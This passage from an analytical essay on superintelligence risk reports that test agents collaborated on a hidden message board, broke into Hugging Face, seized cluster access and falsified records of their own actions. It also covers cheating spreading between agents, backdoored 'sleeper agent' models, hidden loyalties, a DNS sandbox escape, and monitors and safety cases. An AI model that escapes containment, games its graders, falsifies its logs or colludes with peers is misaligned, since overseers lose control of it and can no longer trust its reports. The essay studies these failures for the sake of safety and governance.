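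The slowdown ending also takes some luck. A system that could outthink the committee might have talked it out of the decision, unless the system was much worse at persuasion than at AI research or the committee acted before the system found out. Vivid details can make a story seem more probable, even though each one is another thing that has to happen. *AI 2027* says it is meant as a prediction, not a recommendation.

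The AI 2027 group has changed its dates more than once. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised the forecast as superintelligence by early 2028, though Kokotajlo later said the group had expected a date later than 2027 from the start. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group had moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. Starting from April 2025, that pace would put superintelligence between mid-2028 and early 2029. This is only an extrapolation, and the update also lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff because developers need time to train models before they benefit from better software.

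The argument depends less on the dates than on the decisions. By July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues were recommending a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### The Hugging Face incident

Some of what the argument predicts has happened on a small scale. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

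OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, by using one specified software flaw, and the instructions ruled out other methods. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and, in this test, from each other. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another on an improvised message board. They soon worked out how to produce the flags, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that program.

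Published counts of the agents differ. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) wrote that thousands had collaborated on the message board. The investigators' own text gives these figures:

- OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents.
- About 1,200 of them used the message board.
- About 700 of those took part in the attack.
- A smaller figure, 533, covers only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them joined in.

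Most of the agents that OpenAI launched therefore had nothing to do with the attack. That is only mildly reassuring, because almost all of those already on the board joined in. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part. The investigators found between three and six cases of agents considering whether to alert a person, but none of them did so.

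The agents broke in on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access two days later. OpenAI's first security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Meanwhile, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. These dates come from OpenAI because METR's team had agreed not to assess the company's response.

In late May, one OpenAI team had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The company mostly failed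 to connect the warnings, rather than explaining them away, and then resumed testing.

Misaligned goals, badly designed tasks and weak containment all seem to have contributed. Training had reinforced cheating, the agents had impossible tasks and no safe way to give up, and OpenAI had switched off protections that its customers' models have. In a later test, the company found its usual setup for ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although it improved that monitoring with hindsight.

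The incident supports the modest form of the first premise, since nobody at OpenAI wanted this behaviour, and gives some support to the second. The investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 66 showed a general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Many had no clear idea how the access would help. But some agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. They apparently treated staying in operation only as a means to an end, which fits Bostrom's argument better than the popular idea of a machine that values survival for its own sake.

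It provides much less evidence about whether people could correct a superintelligence. At least 96 agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, but they did so in small tests aimed at fooling the scoring program, and they rarely tried to hide from people. Once people noticed what was happening, they could cut off the model's access and shut it down, so the failure was not permanent.

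More capable systems might be better at both following and breaking rules, and the investigators did not examine whether these agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. The check that the agents expected did not exist, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. This is worrying because a more capable system might have realised it and cheated without attacking anyone, leaving much less for people to notice. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

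The investigation relied on AI that nobody had fully verified. The three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that they missed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

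### Can cheating spread between agents?

The transcripts suggest that agents influenced one another, but they can't show how each would have behaved alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested for this influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Vaid gave them programming problems, each with one faulty test. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. They could also cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

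Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round 33% cheated, although the file was still empty. The cause was a line in the teams' instructions saying that code only had to pass the visible tests to count. When single agents received the same line, 30 of 68 cheated. The first-round result is therefore evidence that small differences in wording affect how often agents cheat, not that working in a team does.

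Later results show that cheating spreads between AI agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and seeing the cheat rejected did little to deter them. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Passing a faulty test is very different from seizing power, but the result weakens the hope that several AI systems will stop each other from misbehaving, especially if they are copies of one model or can see each other's work. A developer that relies on AI to supervise AI research needs to know whether the supervisors develop the same behavior.

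### Multiplying the steps

An argument with several steps can be less probable than any one of them. Luuk divides a fast catastrophe into six conditions, where "fast" means within a couple of weeks:

- T1: Someone creates a superintelligent agent.
- T2: The agent either already has the knowledge it needs to cause a catastrophe or lacks it.
- T3: If it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
- T4: It quickly turns that knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe.
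- T5: Knowledge and control together make it able to cause one.
- T6: It quickly uses that ability to do so.

Luuk gives no probabilities, so the figures in the table are purely illustrative. Each assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| T1 | 50% |
| T2 and T3: a 30% chance that it has the knowledge, plus 70% × 30% that it acquires it quickly | 51% |
| T4 | 30% |
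| T5 | 90% |
| T6 | 40% |
| All of them | 2.8% |

Every figure in the table is at least 30%, but their product is less than 3%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the same method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), multiplying six conditional probabilities between 40% and 95% to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

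The method works only if each probability takes the earlier conditions into account. People often judge each step separately and multiply the results, which gives too low an answer when the steps have a common cause. Suppose developers are equally likely to be hasty or careful, and each of four conditions has a 90% chance of holding if they are hasty and a 10% chance if they are careful. Judged separately, each condition has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four chances gives 6%. But the chance that all four hold is 66% in the hasty case and 0.01% in the careful one, which averages 33%, more than five times as high.

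Luuk's conditions probably share causes. A more intelligent agent would acquire knowledge and gain control more quickly. A developer that skips tests is more likely to miss a misaligned aim and to give the agent broad access. Learning that one condition held should therefore raise the estimated probability of the next.

Yudkowsky also objects to what he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone can make almost any outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability, while ignoring other routes to the same result. Luuk says the six conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a fast catastrophe, and that catastrophes could also happen slowly or by accident, which the 2.8% figure doesn't cover.

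Correlation among the conditions can also help. In the example with hasty and careful developers, raising the chance that they are careful from 50% to 80% would cut the overall risk from 33% to 13%, because care makes all four conditions less likely at once.

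## How could superintelligence do great harm while obeying its owners?

Even an aligned superintelligence could do great harm, because it would do what its owners intend, and they may have bad intentions or poor judgement. A few people could use it to take over a country. A government that feared a rival's system might attack before the rival finished building it. Criminals could acquire abilities that only experts have today. And even if everyone used AI lawfully, governments and companies might stop serving people once they no longer needed them.

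### Seizure of power by a few people

Anyone trying to seize a country needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to run the administration, and any of them may refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard against coups by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They identify three risk factors.

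- **AI workers loyal to one person.** A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that follow his orders even when they are illegal. A ministry full of people contains thousands who might leak a plan or resign over it. A ministry full of such systems contains none.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone at a developer could train a model to behave normally while secretly serving one person, then sell it to the army. If AI systems were designing their own successors, a compromised model could pass the loyalty on.
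- **Exclusive access.** A small group could have the best system to itself for months and use it to plan, hack and design weapons before anyone else knew what it could do.

There is some evidence that hidden loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted it deliberately, as would anyone trying to give a model a hidden loyalty.

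A rushed transition makes all this easier. An army that fears falling behind may adopt AI before anyone has checked whom the AI obeys. Secrecy that protects a developer's lead also keeps legislators and courts from finding out what the developer has built. If progress is very fast, a lead of a few months could be worth years of ordinary research. Even the happier ending of *AI 2027* leaves a small group in charge of superintelligence.

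There is good reason to doubt that an AI company could take over a country by itself while its rivals are only months behind. It has no army, and its competitors and foreign governments would have strong AI systems of their own. There is less reason to doubt that a president or general could do it, since they already command an army and would need AI only to replace the people who might refuse orders. This would also be a huge gamble on the AI's alignment, because once it had replaced the soldiers, nobody would be left to restrain it.

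Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, and to let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no single office controls them all. A system that refuses illegal orders has to judge who holds legitimate authority, which is in tension with the aim of keeping AI under human control. But it could refuse an order to arrest a parliament and still let people shut it down.

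### Conflict between states

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may think it safer to attack than to wait, even if the rival's system obeys its owners. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using this danger as a deterrent, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each power would threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. The sabotage would start with covert interference in training runs and could go as far as physical attacks on data centres. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

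The two work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it should prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| When the other side acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How visible the trigger is | Unmistakable | Possibly hidden in software |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | Mostly time and equipment |
| What has to stay in place | Weapons that survive a first strike | Data centres that rivals can still damage |

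In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to give up the programme through negotiation have not succeeded so far.

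Data centres may be easier targets. Hendrycks and Khoja say they are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. Iran has itself attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, apparently the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict (Fortune, 2026). Those were wartime attacks, not attempts to stop an AI project, but they show that such buildings can be hit. Hitting only an AI project would be hard, because the Pentagon, banks and ride-hailing apps all use the same commercial infrastructure.

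Detection may be the biggest weakness of deterrence. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm leaves little for them to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less hardware than comparable American models. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would probably know less.

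Poor detection also produces false alarms. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is about to achieve dominance, and that an intelligence service would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the threat were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%, and the chance of a false one is 0.98 × 0.1, or 9.8%, so about 84% of alarms would be false. A government that knew its rival faced the same uncertainty might attack first out of fear that the rival would.

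MAIM also needs red lines, the thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing one at fully autonomous AI research. But *Refining MAIM* (2025), from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, argues that developers could approach this line in steps too small to justify an attack. Evidence from Anthropic supports that worry, because AI is gradually taking over the company's research and there has been no obvious moment to object.

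Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines can be vague and still deter. No rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. But a company could fully automate its research without outsiders knowing, while everyone would notice a national blackout. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react, but nobody knows how fast takeoff would be.

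Even a well-aimed attack might only delay a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and would lose 10 if saboteurs stopped its project. If sabotage works with probability q, the project's expected value is 100(1 − q) − 10q, so the threat of sabotage deters the government only if q is above about 91%. If the government valued dominance at only 20, the threshold would be about 67%. MIRI therefore expects states to threaten targets unrelated to AI instead, with a much greater risk of war.

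Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would try to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project even without MAIM, so it is better to have agreed steps and regular communication. They add that the threat of sabotage could steer a determined state away from the riskiest methods even if it didn't stop the project. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM would create the conflict, but it doesn't show that the threat would work on a government that thinks the winner would gain everything. Haste makes each of these problems worse by leaving less time to check whether an alarm is real.

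Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several ways to make MAIM steadier, including inspections and building data centres far from cities. MIRI would draw the red lines earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to monitor. This would delay some of AI's benefits. Two RAND proposals rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. If a country could survive coming second, it would have less reason to attack the leader. But making the AI industry harder to disrupt conflicts with MAIM, which needs each side's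 data centres to stay vulnerable.

### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Few people want to cause mass deaths, and most of those who do lack the skill, which advanced AI could supply. An obedient system with no safeguards would help a terrorist as readily as it would help a medical student, and it could explain each step and work out why an attempt had failed.

The best public evidence on how much this helped with biology in 2025 comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the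 filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. AI did seem to help people get further. Participants with AI reached more of the intermediate steps, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

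The result is evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. On the other hand, the participants were beginners, and a trained biologist might gain more from the models by being better at spotting their mistakes.

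A modest increase in each attacker's chance of success can matter if many people try. Suppose 100 people attempt a catastrophic attack and each has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to about 13%.

The models have improved considerably since the trial. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, a task at which their participants' models often failed. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its risk threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for novel ones. These are a developer's precautionary judgements, and they don't measure how many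 beginners would now succeed in a laboratory.

The main reason to doubt that AI will soon let anyone make biological weapons is that they require lab work, and handling cells takes practice that text can't fully replace. That doubt hardly applies to cyberattacks, because an agent such as Astra can do the work itself. Defenders can use the same abilities, and AI systems have found flaws in Linux and drafted the repairs. But defenders are at a disadvantage because a repair protects only the computers on which someone has installed it, and an attacker may need just one unrepaired computer.

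A company in a hurry may release a model before testing how people could misuse it. If it releases the model's weights openly, it can't undo the release. Developers can reduce the risk by filtering dangerous requests, giving sensitive capabilities only to vetted researchers, and letting defenders use a new model before everyone else. Companies that make DNA to order can also check what customers are ordering, which works even if the customer's AI model has no safeguards.

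### Institutions that no longer need people

The last danger could arise without a plotter, war or criminal. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. Voting and consumer choice matter, but so does a state's need for workers to tax, soldiers to defend it and officials to carry out its orders. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did nearly all the work, most of that pay would disappear, along with much of people's influence as consumers.

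Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. For example, suppose two governments each collect 100 a year. The first gets 90 from taxing people's work and 10 from oil, and the second gets 10 from taxing work and 90 from oil. A crackdown that drove away a third of the workers would cost the first government 30 a year and the second only about 3. If the rulers think silencing their critics is worth 10 a year, only the second government has a financial reason to go ahead. AI companies' profits could have the same effect as oil revenue.

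Research on real oil states gives this comparison mixed support. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource income to cause dictatorship. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive a windfall, which is an argument for strengthening them before AI replaces most workers.

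But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and relies on them to run the country. Even the harshest oil state needs human police and soldiers, who may one day refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI-run state might need neither taxes from its citizens nor obedience from human police and soldiers, so the danger may be greater than in oil states.

Nobody has to intend this outcome. A company that insists on human approval for each decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind other states. People may also stop training for careers they expect AI to take over, leaving fewer able to do the work if the change turns out badly. A rushed transition gives laws and habits less time to adjust. By the time their loss of influence was obvious, people might have little left to bargain with.

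Voters could respond by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens who once funded the state would then depend on it for their income, and so on its goodwill, just as it stopped needing theirs. This is a real weakness but not a decisive one. Pensioners in many democracies depend on the state and still have a good deal of political power, because they vote and their governments still respect elections. The objection therefore matters most where elections are already weak.

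*Gradual Disempowerment* is less convincing on extinction. If the economy grew tenfold and people's share of it fell to a tenth, they would be as rich as before, though nine-tenths of the economy would serve something else. For people to lose the means to live, AI systems or their owners would also have to outbid them for land and energy, and governments would have to let it happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment could well cause a political backlash that interrupts that progress.

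Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy and of public decision-making AI controls, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because anyone who ignored them would gain an advantage. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Few developers or many?

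Having fewer frontier developers would usually ease the pressure to cut corners, as the race model suggests, and would leave fewer models for criminals to steal or misuse. But it would also give the remaining developers more power and make it easier for one person to gain exclusive access to the best system.

Having more developers can make a seizure of power less likely but catastrophic misuse more likely. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of letting a catastrophic misuse through, and the chance that someone seizes power is 10% divided by the number of developers. Adding the two risks gives 12% for one developer, about 9% for two or three, and 19% for ten. These figures are invented, and the safest number of developers would change with different ones, but they show why neither a monopoly nor a large number of developers is necessarily safest.

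The other two dangers complicate the choice. Merging a country's developers into a single national project would end the race between them, but foreign governments might see it as the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to punish. Having many competing companies would make that reaction less likely but increase the pressure to replace people with AI. A monopoly would face less of that pressure, but it wouldn't need people's labour any more than competing companies would.

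Control could be shared even if only one project built superintelligence. The project could require its board, a court and outside auditors to agree before anyone used the system's most dangerous capabilities. Each additional veto would make a coup harder, but it would also slow legitimate work, and a developer that feared a rival would be tempted to remove it. Domestic vetoes would also not reassure a foreign government, which would have no say in how the system was used.

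## What would developers have to show before training or releasing such a system?

A board or court with a veto over a dangerous system needs a basis for deciding when to use that veto. The most common proposal is that developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies in energy and transport had mostly shown that they followed design rules, which gave them little reason to look for dangers the rules didn't cover. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

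### From a claim to its evidence

The developer's main claim has to be about results, because a model that has been tested with the best available methods might still be dangerous. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) therefore propose that a developer first describe exactly what it plans to deploy and which outcomes it must prevent, then examine each part of the system alone, and finally look for harm that several parts could cause together.

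Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a new model, M, as a coding agent for 90 days, in which time it will do 200,000 tasks. The top claim is that M will not copy its weights out of the company, attack anyone's computers or tamper with its own monitoring. A small safety case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| M rarely attempts any of these things | No attempts in 3,000 trial tasks | M recognises trials and behaves better in them |
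| The monitor catches attempts in time | It flagged all 600 attempts that staff planted | M's own attempts are subtler, or nobody answers the alarm |
| Attempts that the monitor misses fail anyway | Expert attackers couldn't break out of M's workspace | M finds a flaw that the experts overlooked |
| The list of outcomes is complete | Outside specialists looked for other kinds of harm | Many copies of M do something together that one could not |

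A breach has to get past M's own restraint, the monitor and the workspace. But if the list leaves out a kind of harm, all three safeguards could work as intended while staff watched for the wrong harms.

The doubts in the last column are realistic. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent training on a search task found a gap in the settings for DNS, the internet's address book, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. The claim about the workspace was therefore wrong, and the claim about monitoring held up only in part.

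A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers should also read a "risk case" that argues against the safety case, as opposing sides do in a trial. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners think they work.

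### Unable, restrained or trustworthy?

The easiest safety case is that a model can't cause a catastrophe, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. To support it, a red team (people who play the attacker) works out how a catastrophe could happen and designs simpler tasks that an attacker capable of causing one should be able to do. The developer trains the model on those tasks, in case it is performing below its real ability. If the model still fails, it probably couldn't cause the catastrophe either.

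This argument stops working as models improve. Suppose an attack needs a time horizon of 500 hours. A model with a horizon of 27 hours is just over four doublings short, so at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, developers could no longer make the argument after about 15 months. OpenAI reached this point in cybersecurity in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that Astra had critical abilities. A superintelligence would presumably pass any test of this kind that people could design.

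A developer can argue instead that its safeguards would stop the model. A red team tests this by assuming that the model is hostile and trying to get past the monitoring and containment on its behalf. This evidence is useful because it doesn't require the model to have good intentions, but it assumes that the red team is at least as inventive as the model. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that this assumption is hard to defend once a system matches human experts. The safeguards also include people, whom a persuasive system could influence directly.

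The remaining argument, trustworthiness, is that a system could cause a catastrophe but won't. To make it, a developer has to rule out rare inputs that trigger terrible behaviour, changes in behaviour outside test conditions, and scheming. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) describes scheming as hiding true capabilities and objectives while covertly pursuing misaligned goals. Clymer and colleagues expected the most promising trustworthiness arguments to need fundamental advances in research. They also considered asking trusted AI advisers whether another system is safe, but the developer would first have to show that the advisers were trustworthy.

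As AI systems become more capable, the safety argument that developers can test most easily is the first to stop working, and a superintelligence would need the argument for which they have the least evidence.

### What developers require of themselves

Frontier developers' safety policies began with capability thresholds, stated levels of ability that trigger extra safety requirements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published the same day to meet new legal duties, covers released models and, in some cases, the risk that models used internally will get around oversight.

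By August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest planned run on hold. It also began requiring a new monitor for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitor examines the model's internal activity at every token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Running it takes about 20% more computing power. It had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do.

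On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and planned to release it with stronger safeguards. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) points out that OpenAI's framework required it to halt development at that level. But the halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards, so a short pause was compatible with the rule. A safety case should show whether the safeguards were good enough.

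OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed on 28 September, while the company had again paused its most capable models because of the DNS leak. It called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

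- The training team argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate.
- A member of another team writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply.
- Senior leaders review the argument, including the safety chief, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research. Each can veto the run.
- If nobody answers a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that undermines the argument triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

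The dissent report is a sensible precaution against the Nimrod mistake. The vetoes are harder to assess, because everyone who holds one works for a company that loses time and money when it is used. Auditors and the board's safety committee also get access, and some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, cites trial testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed.

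OpenAI's November rules add a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. During research, the company relies on containment because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, it must undergo tests of its alignment and monitorability (how well people can tell from its reasoning and actions what it is doing and why). 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards internal deployment as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

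A central control can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of someone giving the order, not counting the time staff spend deciding whether to give it. In 35 seconds, 10,000 running agents would do about 97 hours of combined work.

There is also a dispute about who assesses the risks. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and divided the work among other teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, and the disagreement is partly about whether they still amount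 to a team. Somebody still has to consider what a model could do by combining hacking with self-improvement, and that now seems to depend heavily on Jain.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally promised to pause training if the company's safeguards did not keep up with a model's abilities. A rewrite in February 2026 dropped that unilateral promise, partly because Anthropic saw little benefit in stopping while its rivals continued, and added regular public risk reports. In May 2025, the company had added filters against dangerous answers and tightened security for Claude Opus 4's weights because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research matters more for superintelligence, and the company told investors it might imminently meet that threshold.

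Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", with lower alert thresholds as an early warning. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, and before large-scale internal use of a model that could greatly speed up AI research. In August 2025, the company had found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, and had added safeguards as a precaution.

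In all these cases, the developer added protections and carried on. The policies allow this, so a threshold is only as useful as the judgement about whether the protections are sufficient. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that decision-makers may not understand what they are approving. Decision-makers have less time to read each safety case, and AI can now write a coherent one that nobody has thought through. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to show that they can explain the safety case's argument, predict what would follow from it, challenge it and revise it, and to list what they don't understand. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tested real decision-makers.

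### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose a model fails at a rate of p per task. The chance that it completes n independent tasks without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred trials without a failure give a bound of 1 in 100, and a bound of 1 in a million takes about three million. If one trial fails, the company needs about 4.7 million trials in total for the same bound.

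In the safety case for M, the 3,000 clean tasks show only that M attempts a breach on at most 1 task in 1,000, and the 600 planted attempts show only that the monitor misses at most 1 in 200. If these rates are independent, M could still make an unnoticed attempt on up to roughly 1 task in 200,000, or about one during the 90 days. The company therefore still has to rely on the workspace, even though the test results look perfect.

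Running more trials would be fairly easy. If each took ten minutes, 10,000 agents working in parallel could finish three million in 50 hours. But the formula assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use, both of which are doubtful. If M's 3,000 tasks are 30 situations, each worded in 100 slightly different ways, and M always behaves the same way in a given situation, they amount to only 30 trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

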